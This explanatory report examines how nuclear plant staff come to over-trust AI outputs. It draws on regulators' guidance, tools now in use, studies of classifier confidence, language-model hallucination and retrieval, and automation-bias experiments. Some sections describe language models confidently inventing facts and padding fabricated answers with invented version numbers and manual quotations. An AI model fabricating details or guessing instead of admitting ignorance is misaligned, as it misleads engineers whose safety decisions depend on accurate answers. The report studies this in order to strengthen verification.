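# Operator Overreliance on AI Outputs in Nuclear Safety Work

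## AI in nuclear work and the operator's role

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting or acting on a system's output more readily than its accuracy in that situation warrants. In nuclear facilities, this can involve an operator at a control desk, an inspector reading ultrasonic traces from a weld, or an engineer writing the argument that a modification is safe. Many of them now use AI software to search records, draft documents and propose diagnoses. Some of its outputs will be plausible but wrong. Whether such an output causes harm depends on what the person does with it and on the other safeguards between that person and the reactor.

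### The people and their duties

A small crew runs a power reactor from the control room, day and night. They watch the plant's indications, follow written procedures for normal running, alarms and emergencies, and start, stop or adjust equipment. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these people individually. In Britain, the company that holds the site licence appoints "duly authorised persons" to control operations that may affect safety. Industry documents often call that company the operator. In this report, "operator" means a person who runs or supervises plant equipment, and "licensee" means the company.

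Inspectors look for damage before it causes a failure. They send ultrasound through welds, pass electromagnetic probes along steam generator tubes, and compare the results with those of earlier years. Regulators also employ inspectors, who check the licensee's work more than the equipment itself. Safety engineers calculate how the plant would behave in a fault, judge whether a proposed change alters the result, and write the documents on which the regulator bases its decision. Their mistakes can go unnoticed for years because they have no effect until a fault occurs and the equipment is needed.

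American and British engineers use the word "safety-related" differently. Under US federal regulations, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after the accidents considered in the plant's design, to keep the reactor coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a serious release. This includes the automatic system that shuts down the reactor. British regulators call that system a safety system, and use "safety-related" for equipment that matters to safety but isn't part of a safety system, such as the controls that hold the reactor steady in normal running. They also grade safety functions in categories A to C and equipment in classes 1 to 3. Neither usage fits an AI document assistant well, because the assistant is not plant equipment, yet a wrong answer from it can end up in a maintenance instruction for a cooling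 pump. In this report, a safety-related application is any use of AI in which a wrong output could affect nuclear safety, whatever the formal class of the software.

### Layers of protection

Nuclear designers assume that people and equipment will sometimes fail. They therefore hold that a plant should have several independent and redundant layers of defence, so that safety never depends on one alone. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, restates this principle for AI. Some layers are physical, such as the metal cladding round the fuel, the closed coolant circuit and the containment building. Others are automatic, such as the protection system that trips the reactor when a measurement crosses its limit, without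 waiting for a person to decide. Others are human, such as a second person verifying a valve line-up or a reviewer reading a calculation before anyone uses it.

The protection depends as much on the independence of the checks as on their number. Suppose, for illustration, that an author and a reviewer each miss one error in 100. If their misses are independent, one error in 10,000 gets past both. But if the reviewer checks the draft with the same AI system the author used to write it, the reviewer will tend to miss the same errors, and the combined rate rises towards one in 100. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the three regulators warn of it for AI systems installed across several reactor facilities.

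### Why operators trust their instruments

An operator cannot see the core and knows it only through meters, displays and alarms, so training teaches operators to believe what the panel shows. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, operators have reason to trust the indications because they are reliable and predictable, operators can memorise the logic circuits behind them, and a failure is usually easy to notice.

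A faulty instrument reading is easy to notice because the plant measures important quantities more than once. In a channel check, typically done once a shift, operators compare the readings of independent instrument channels that measure the same thing. If three channels give the water level in a vessel as 52, 51 and 38 per cent, the third is suspect. But channels can also fail together, for instance through a shared power supply, so operators also check instruments that measure other quantities. A real leak that lowers the level should also change pressures and flows, and should leave water where there was none before. If none of that has happened, the level reading is doubtful even if all the channels agree.

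The cross-check failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open. The panel light showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had gone off, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. High temperatures in the discharge pipe suggested it was still open, but the crew attributed them to a known leak, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

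An AI output differs from a meter reading on most of these points. The regulators note that many modern AI systems are black boxes that give the user little information on how they produced an output. They also wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. It also isn't obvious what would count as a channel check for an AI output. Asking the same system the same question twice doesn't count, since both answers come from the same model and the same records. Opening the source document behind an answer comes much closer, but it works only if someone does it and the system has found the right document.

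### Terms for misplaced trust

Human factors specialists, who study how people and technical systems work together, use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, the software attributes an alarm to a faulty sensor, and the engineer closes the case even though a second sensor shows the same rise in temperature. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when nobody checks a rising temperature because no warning appeared.

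Complacency is a decline in monitoring of a system that has usually worked well. The regulators describe its end state as a person who no longer watches the system and so is no longer an effective backup. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An operator who second-guesses every correct output also has poorly calibrated trust, and loses whatever benefit the system could bring. The situation matters because a tool may be dependable on common pumps but poor on a rare valve, and an average accuracy figure would not show the difference.

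### The regulators' four regions

Calibrated trust matters more in some uses of AI than in others. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC classify uses of AI by how significant a failure would be for safety or security and by how autonomous the system is. Autonomy ranges from AI that informs a human decision to AI that makes the decision itself, either under human supervision or with little or no human intervention.

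| | AI informs a human decision | AI decides, with human supervision or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no impact on safety or security** | Region one: greater flexibility in deployment | Region two: less time for people to respond to a fault |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can verify an output before anyone acts on it, as in aids to the design or maintenance of safety systems | Region four: people may be unable to verify an output in time, as in AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

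The lower row of the table holds the cases of most concern, divided by whether a person has time to check the AI's output. In region three, a person can check the output before anyone acts on it. An unrevealed error could still do significant harm, so the regulators call for a robust verification process. In region four, a person might technically be able to check the output but may not be able to do so within a reasonable time. Safety must then depend on the AI system working properly, or on more robust equipment that contains its failures. The regulators put no figure on "reasonable". They say that their scheme does not quantify risk, and it is not a set of requirements.

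An engineer can check an AI output only when the plant allows enough time. Suppose it takes forty minutes to trace an AI diagnosis back through the work orders and sensor records behind it. The engineer can easily do this for a repair planned for next week, but not for an alarm that demands a response within ten minutes. In the alarm case, the engineer is in roughly the same position as a supervisor in region four, even though the software only advises. The label "advisory" is therefore less assurance than it seems that anyone can catch an error.

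Overreliance produces the same result even when there is enough time. If the engineer has a week but accepts the diagnosis without reading it, they have not done the verification that region three depends on. The regulators say more generally that people who assume the machine is always correct effectively bypass human verification.

The upper row also carries risk. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a turbine, outside the reactor's safety systems, and identifies maintenance that the plant could drop. Nobody would class this recommendation as a matter of reactor safety, but with less maintenance the turbine may have more needless trips. Each turbine trip can trip the reactor, and each reactor trip places a demand on the protection systems.

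### What is in use in late 2026

When the regulators published their paper in September 2024, they could cite only limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications. Adoption has since grown quickly, mostly for paperwork. In November 2024 the Californian company Atomic Canyon announced an installation at the Diablo Canyon plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, it was considered the first on-site use of generative AI (software that composes text) at a US nuclear power plant. By October 2026 IEEE Spectrum had reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to adopt AI that year and that most had accepted, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

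The broadest offering is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon (2026) opened to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One assistant answers plain-language questions from industry documents, and another searches operating experience, the industry's record of past events. The underlying search engine matches passages by meaning as well as by keyword and, according to World Nuclear News, was trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. NIVA's answers cite the source records so that users can check them. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) explains that the system also draws on proprietary material such as corrective procedures for equipment. Atomic Canyon reports early benefits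 but no error rate, and "fleetwide availability" does not show how often people use the tool or for what.

Another use for AI is sorting defect reports. Plants document every problem, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, according to IEEE Spectrum. Someone must then decide which reports matter. The Arizona company Nuclearn sells a product for this corrective action work, and tools for engineering and document search. It claims more than 65 US partners. Some licensees build their own tools. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes assistants that Southern Nuclear has developed on Microsoft's Copilot.

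Designers of new reactors use AI at an earlier stage. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), TerraPower's founder Bill Gates said in October that the company uses it to check plans and designs for its reactor in Wyoming. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told the same newspaper that AI helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents. He said it gets them 70 to 90 per cent of the way, but that the expert must examine the result and remains responsible. This is a clear example of region three work, and nothing in the draft shows where the missing 10 to 30 per cent is. In November 2026 NuScale Power (2026), which designs small modular reactors, announced that after a pilot it was extending an AI platform called Gordian across licensing, quality assurance, supply chain and other document-heavy work.

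AI for weld inspection is at the pilot stage. Software marks suspect signals in the inspection data, and a qualified inspector decides what they are. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC caution that a model trained on one type of metal weld may not work on another, so a good pilot result holds only for the welds it covered. For simulator training, Nuclearn (2026) and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced an agreement in August to build AI into GSE's products, so that instructors could write scenarios in ordinary language and receive automatic summaries of trainees' performance. The announcement names no plant that trains its crews this way yet.

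None of this software controls a US power reactor. IEEE Spectrum reported that the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That is true of the controls, but operations also include diagnosing equipment problems and managing alarms. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which helps staff do both in real time by combining sensor data with work history, operator logs and procedures. The company says that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster, though it publishes no figures. A person still makes the decision, but someone who must tell a nuisance alarm from a real fault within minutes has far less time to check the AI's output than someone drafting a licence application.

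Automatic control of reactors is advancing separately. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Such automation need not involve AI. The three regulators use "automation" only for systems that follow rules fixed in advance, such as reactor protection, and "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated.

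The next AI products are meant for use closer to the control desk. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026, and Nuclearn intends to use simulator data to build what it calls AI-assisted operator decision support. Operators would then get advice from an AI system alongside readings from the instruments they have learned to trust.

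## How an AI output can be wrong and look right

A trained model returns an answer to almost any input it can process, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. The answer has the usual format, such as a fault name, a date, a box drawn round a flaw or a paragraph of text, so an error rarely changes how the output looks. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, explains how this happens in ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) and calls the result "plausible yet wrong".

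### Behaviour that comes from data

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules from a specification, for instance that a pump must stop when its bearing passes 90°C. A reviewer can read the rule, and a tester can check it at 89, 90 and 91°C. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of training examples. No single weight corresponds to a written requirement, so engineers can seldom trace an error to a particular part of the model.

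The requirements are also incomplete from the start. Nobody can describe what every crack in every weld looks like, and if designers could, they would probably not need AI to find the cracks. They therefore state the aim loosely ("find cracks") and collect labelled images. Adelard told ONR that the training data then become the specification. The specification therefore lacks anything missing from the images.

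Suppose that most of the cracked welds in a training set of images were photographed by one camera, which stamps the date in a corner. The model can fit its examples by responding to the stamp instead of the crack. When a different camera photographs a cracked weld, the software reports "no defect", the same message the inspector has seen for hundreds of sound welds. Adelard gives a medical parallel, in which an algorithm learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-ray images because most of the positive cases came from that hospital.

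Testing may not expose the fault, because developers usually test a model on images kept back from the same collection, which carry the same stamp. They also cannot test only the boundary cases, as they would with ordinary software, because a model can behave erratically between two test cases. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier ONR study by Adelard, includes a diagram of two defects that the tests miss because they lie between test cases.

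Nuclear plants run normally nearly all the time, so their records contain few faults, yet people most need the software to be right during a fault. Adelard expects more errors on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those that follow the failure of another component. Simulators can supply extra examples, but every simulator simplifies the plant, and developers cannot easily predict how the simplifications will affect the model.

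### A fault that is not on the list

In a hypothetical example, a classifier diagnoses faults in a cooling-water pump from its vibration and temperature. It was trained on three faults: a misaligned shaft, a worn bearing and cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse in the water. The pump now has a cracked shaft, a fault the classifier was not trained on, and its vibration is somewhat like that of a misaligned shaft.

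The model first computes a raw score for each fault on its list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

share of fault i = e^(score i) ÷ [e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3)]

| Fault on the list | Raw score | e^score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
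| Misaligned shaft | 6 | 403.4 | 97.6% |
| Worn bearing | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Cavitation | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |

An AI display can read "Misaligned shaft, confidence 98%" when the shaft is actually cracked. An engineer who trusts the display will schedule a realignment for next month and leave the cracked shaft turning until then.

The software's arithmetic is correct. The formula includes only three faults, so their shares must add up to 100 per cent whatever is wrong with the pump. Softmax also uses only the differences between the scores, so subtracting 10 from each, to give −4, −8 and −9, leaves the percentages unchanged. A signal that fits misalignment well can therefore produce the same 97.6 per cent as a signal that fits none of the three faults well but is closest to misalignment.

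The figure compares three candidates with one another. Finding the probability that the diagnosis is correct would require collecting many cases in which the software showed about 98 per cent, including cases with faults missing from the list, and counting how often it was right. Adelard found little evidence linking such values to the probability of a correct output, and it advised ONR that they should not be relied upon during operation. Years earlier, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had found in experiments that softmax values correspond poorly to confidence, and that unfamiliar inputs seldom produce the even split that a user would read as doubt. In nuclear power, *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) describes fault classifiers that often assign unknown faults to known classes with too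 much confidence.

### Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Developers can calibrate a classifier, which means adjusting its percentages to match observed frequencies, so that about 90 of every 100 diagnoses shown at 90 per cent are correct. One common method divides the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. If that number is 2, the pump's scores become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the shares become 82, 11 and 7 per cent. This is an improvement for the three known faults, because the display no longer overstates the classifier's accuracy. But dividing by a constant cannot change the ranking, so the software still names the wrong fault. The developers also chose the constant by checking cases of known faults, so the 82 per cent holds only for pumps that have one of them.

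A separate check can estimate whether an input resembles the training data. The simplest check uses the softmax value, since *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* also found that it tends to be lower for errors and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers. *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested how well such checks separate unknown faults from known ones in industrial fault diagnosis. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen unknown case is rated more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On three unknown faults, the softmax value scored 0.858, 0.718 and 0.567, while the paper's own method scored 1.0, 0.926 and 0.888.

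Purpose-built detection is worth having, but its success varied with the fault, and no one can list in advance the unknown faults that will occur in a real plant. False alarms also limit its usefulness. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 diagnoses involve an unknown fault, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It raises 108 flags, of which 9 are correct, and misses one unknown fault. A correct flag gives the engineer reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the engineer must still find out what is wrong with the pump.

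### A fixed model in a changing plant

Inputs can also become unfamiliar gradually. Staff replace pumps, move sensors and change operating routines, and instruments age. Most models under consideration for nuclear use have fixed weights after training, so their accuracy can fall as the plant changes. Adelard warned ONR that a change to another component, or to the wider plant, may mean the original training and test data no longer apply.

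Predictions are especially likely to be wrong and look right. A model might forecast when a bearing will fail, having learned from past cases that failure comes at a vibration of 7 mm per second. The true vibration is 5 mm per second and rising by 0.5 a month, which leaves four months. But during an outage, technicians moved the sensor to a stiffer part of the casing, where it registers only 70 per cent of the vibration. The model now receives a reading of 3.5, rising by 0.35 a month, and forecasts failure in ten months. The planner sees a smooth trend and an ordinary date. Nobody can check the forecast until the bearing fails or someone inspects it.

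A model that continued learning in service could adapt to the new sensor position. But its behaviour would keep changing after testing, and the licensee would have to show that every possible change was safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases.

### Why language models invent facts

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text, given the text so far. Its training rewards it for matching the patterns of a huge collection of documents, and a sentence can match them well and still be false. Specialists call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

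"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts from an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones cannot reliably generate only true ones. The paper proves that the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate on the judging task, less two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. For these, the expected error rate after initial training is at least the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of all birthdays wrong.

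A nuclear plant has many facts that, like people's birthdays, can't be reliably inferred from general patterns. Examples include the tightening torque for a particular flange, the number of a breaker, and the current revision of a procedure. Many of these facts don't appear in any public text.

Further training removes some errors but also encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Training on human ratings also encourages guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how it passes on raters' preference for confident, fluent answers.

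Researchers disagree about how far better training could prevent hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents both the incentive explanation and a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid false output on every input. It also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they can give some useful indication of their own uncertainty. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a model that cannot be right about everything could still decline to answer more often. But maintenance queries usually call for free-text answers, and users rarely see any measure of uncertainty alongside them. Adelard advises ONR to assume that hallucinations will occur and to design the surrounding system to catch them.

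*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) illustrates the kind of text output an operator might receive. The researchers connected GPT-4o to live measurements from a laboratory loop, and it recommended control changes in steps of 5 per cent, with a 30-second hold after each. Suppose such a model wrote "10-second hold" by mistake, or added "confirm valve V-12 closed, per section 4.3" when the procedure had no section 4.3. Either instruction would read as well as a correct one.

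Invented details can make a false answer more convincing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, many of them impossible to fulfil. The largest models supported their inventions with version numbers, quotations from vendor manuals and troubleshooting tables, all features that readers use to recognise real documentation. Even in the three models that hallucinated least, only 29 per cent of the hallucinations came with a hedge or warning, compared with 4 per cent in the two oldest models.

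### Measured rates

Fabrication rates vary widely with the task. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references that ten models supplied for academic writing. The share that was fabricated ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted invented names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install. Its rates ranged from 3.63 per cent of mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore had the highest rate in the first study and the lowest in the second. A licensee cannot apply either study's rates to an assistant that answers questions about valves.

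In an earlier study using the same measure, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59 per cent of its package names in 2024. In the package study, the best result was no better in 2026. The newer group included smaller, cheaper models, however, so the comparison somewhat underrates the most advanced ones.

Measurements of AI accuracy on nuclear topics come mainly from examination questions. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. The best, gpt-oss-120B, answered 79.2 per cent correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 78.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 did better on true-or-false questions (79.9 per cent) and short written answers (81.0) than on calculations (72.3), even though the graders accepted any number within 15 per cent of the reference answer.

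An error rate of one in five would be alarming in a plant, but this figure has limitations. The models had to answer without showing any working, which makes calculations harder for them. An older language model wrote some of the questions and reference answers, and a language model also graded the written replies, so some of the recorded errors may come from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. The score also does not separate invented answers from ordinary arithmetic mistakes, and stronger models have appeared since the test.

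### How far retrieval helps

Most document assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents, gives the model the best-matching passages, and has it answer from them rather than from memory alone. The theory of Kalai and colleagues also covers these systems, so nobody should expect retrieval to eliminate false answers.

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, measured the effect on 697 multiple-choice questions from 14 papers of the generic fundamentals examination, which American reactor operators had to pass at 80 per cent. The model was small enough to run on one workstation, and the retrieved passages came from Department of Energy handbooks. They split the handbook text either into pieces of fixed length or along section boundaries. They also tried training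 the model further (fine-tuning) on past questions with worked explanations.

| | No retrieval | Fixed-length passages | Passages by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.6% | 79.8% | 77.6% |

At best, retrieval removed about a quarter of the original model's wrong answers and a sixth of the fine-tuned model's. The strongest combination passed 8 of the 14 exam papers. Retrieval sometimes seemed to lower accuracy. With fixed-length passages, the original model's accuracy on questions containing a diagram fell from 71.3 to 62.5 per cent, though there were only 136 such questions. The examination leaves out plant-specific rules and emergency procedures, where a wrong answer would matter most.

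On the 2015 examination for boiling water reactors, the best combination scored 68 per cent, 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model's score hardly fell. Hwang and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning questions under-represented some of the exam's topics. They warn that an assistant with such a gap will not sound less confident on those topics. The worked explanations used for fine-tuning all ended by stating the correct answer, so the model learned to end with a firm conclusion whether or not the questions had covered the topic well.

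*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes how retrieval can fail in a system built by engineers at Ontario Power Generation, which runs nuclear plants in Canada. The system searches filings about electricity rates, which are long and technical but have no direct bearing on reactor safety. The first version searched once and passed whatever it found to the model. It could miss the relevant passage if the document was split in the wrong place, if the question and the document used different words for the same thing, or if the answer depended on facts from several documents. The model then had no way to recover. Passing on more text was a poor remedy, because answers could get worse as irrelevant material accumulated. Later versions search repeatedly, and read a whole document when the early results justify it. The paper gives no accuracy figures,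 so the size of the improvement is unknown.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes test questions about things that appear nowhere in the supplied documents, so any specific answer must be invented. Most models invented answers more often when they received more text. The most extreme case was Granite-4-Tiny, a small model that invented answers to 96.3 per cent of these questions when given about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

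An AI answer can cite sources and still be wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier finding that one search-based assistant's citations correlated little with the accuracy of its statements. Giving users the source does not always prevent errors either. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 34 people write customer-support dialogues with AI suggestions and a reference document to check them against. Hallucinated suggestions still significantly lowered the quality of their work.

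### Comparison with a faulty instrument

A conventional instrument can also be wrong and look right. A pressure transmitter that has drifted 2 per cent low shows a believable value. But engineers know that transmitters commonly fail by going off scale, freezing or drifting, and a channel check exposes many of these faults. A technician can also test a transmitter at a few points across its range and rely on it in between, because its response follows simple physics.

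An AI model's output is harder to check by comparison, because a second copy of the same classifier repeats the first one's mistake. Language models are a partial exception, because their answers can vary from one attempt to the next. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a study in which models gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but accurate ones for real references. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time, and the correct answer is one.

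An AI model is also harder to repair than a drifting transmitter. A technician can replace the transmitter, which restores known behaviour and leaves the other channels as they were. Retraining a model to remove one error can change its response to any input, and may introduce errors where it used to be right.

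## Why people accept wrong outputs

A wrong output does no harm if the recipient compares it with other evidence and notices the conflict. People often skip this comparison, even when the evidence is on the same screen. The psychologist Skitka measured how often 80 students skipped it in a simple flight simulation, described in *Automation*, a decades-old report to NASA. Each student spent just over an hour using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. The student had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint.

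Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
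| 12 events on which it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (errors of commission). They still scored higher overall because the aid was right about most events.

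Each failure of the aid lowered the score by about half a correct response, and each correct prompt raised it by about an eighth of one. At these rates, an aid that was right less than about 80 per cent of the time would have lowered the total score, assuming the students still checked it as little. This calculation gives all events equal weight, but in a plant the few that the software gets wrong could include the most dangerous.

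The students believed the aid could make mistakes. They estimated its reliability at about 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a systematic review that also found automation bias among users who knew their system was imperfect. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

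### The output arrives first

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, explains that people tend to anchor on an AI recommendation, using it as the starting point for their own thinking. They then gather information to decide whether they agree with it, and tend to favour information that supports it.

An engineer reads "Misaligned shaft, confidence 98%" when the pump's shaft is actually cracked. The engineer checks whether the vibration record fits misalignment, finds that it roughly does because the two faults can look alike, and approves the realignment. A colleague who had started from the vibration record might have listed both faults and ordered a test to distinguish them. If the record already contained evidence against misalignment, the first engineer's approval was an error of commission.

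Stein calls this effect hypothesis narrowing, and it can cause errors of omission too. If software lists five problems in a safety document, the reviewer will probably examine those five closely. A sixth problem that the software missed gets less attention than it would have if the reviewer had started with the document.

People also give up correct views they have already formed, which anchoring doesn't explain, so forming a view first offers only partial protection. According to Stein, clinicians in controlled studies changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

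### Checking costs effort

An engineer who skips a check may be making a sensible judgement about time. If, for example, a check takes ten minutes and always exposes any error, an engineer using a tool that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases will find, on average, one error in every 20 checks, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. With a tool that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, finding each error takes nearly 17 hours.

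Even then, the check is worthwhile if an undetected error would do more harm than the loss of 17 hours of work. A mistaken maintenance instruction for a cooling pump could easily do that much harm, whereas a misfiled report about a cracked sidewalk would not. But the check feels less worthwhile than it is, because the engineer spends the ten minutes today and the harm may fall on somebody else years later.

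Skitka tested what happens when checking takes no effort. In three written scenarios, 200 students read that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and learned how reliable each one was. In the aircraft scenario, the two sources indicated that different engines should be shut down. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but the two most common scores exactly match those of someone who follows the more reliable source and always chooses the same one when both are equally reliable.

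In another scenario, 61 of the students imagined being the shift supervisor at a nuclear power plant. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported no fault. Again, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. They chose to shut down about 68 per cent of the time, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity.

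Skitka inferred from these results that the students in the flight simulation obeyed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and trusted the computer more. This is plausible, but people in the scenarios only said what they would do. Stein describes pilots who said a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but who then shut one down in a simulator because of such an alert. In a real event, a person may see a reading that contradicts the computer and still follow the computer.

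Because of this preference for action, people may accept a wrong recommendation to do something more readily than one to leave things alone. Shutting down a reactor is usually the cautious choice, but the same tendency could lead someone to close a valve that should stay open.

### Rare errors teach people not to check

Skipping a check saves time and causes no trouble when the output is correct, so after enough repetitions it becomes a habit. Stein calls this "learned carelessness" and warns that a review aid with 95 per cent accuracy may cause its most serious failures after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

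Users who check less catch fewer errors, which makes the tool appear more accurate and strengthens the habit of accepting its outputs. A user who receives 20 outputs a day from a tool with a 1 per cent error rate gets one wrong output every five working days. If the user catches 30 per cent of these errors, they find one about every 17 working days. That is three errors in every 1,000 outputs, so the user may conclude that the tool is 99.7 per cent accurate rather than 99 per cent.

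Operators who habitually rely on AI can accept a wrong output because they stop looking for evidence against it, and can miss a problem because they take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

Endsley calls the general problem the "automation conundrum". As automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people who oversee it become less likely to notice critical information or be able to take over. In the flight simulation, the aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, which gave the students frequent reminders to be careful. Plant staff might use an AI assistant for months between noticeable failures. The experiment may therefore understate how much checking declines over long use, though it was too short to measure by how much.

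### Attention moves elsewhere

People can watch only a few things closely at once, so they attend less to whatever a machine is already monitoring. This saves effort, but when the machine misses a problem, the person may miss it too because they have not looked at the relevant display for some time. This is an error of omission. Inattention can also contribute to errors of commission. If an alert interrupts a demanding task, accepting its advice is the quickest way back to that task.

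Students with the aid paid too little attention to the gauges to notice many of the unannounced events, but they did no better on the joystick task and reported as much effort as students without it. A plant manager therefore shouldn't assume that the attention an AI monitor saves will go to more important work.

People cannot reliably tell when their attention has slipped, so operators' assurances that they are still watching closely are weak evidence. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's own ratings of how well they understood a situation and objective measurements of their understanding. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent thought the car's autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45 per cent reported greater complacency and 15 per cent reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving.

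People can compensate for an unreliable system by paying more attention when it is likely to fail, but only if they know when that is. For example, an operator may know that a level gauge becomes unreliable at low pressure and watch it more carefully then. With a machine-learning model, even the developers may not know which conditions cause errors.

### Fluent language passes for understanding

When a colleague explains a pump fault in precise technical language, the language is some evidence that the colleague understands pumps, because most people who can write such an explanation have learned the subject. Language models can write this way even when they are wrong, so a reader who takes precise language as a sign of understanding will find a wrong answer convincing.

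Endsley argues in a 2023 essay that more natural communication makes it harder for people to judge how trustworthy an AI system is. The essay's description of what ChatGPT can do is out of date, but its argument doesn't depend on the model being poor, because improved models still produce some errors and those errors are just as well written.

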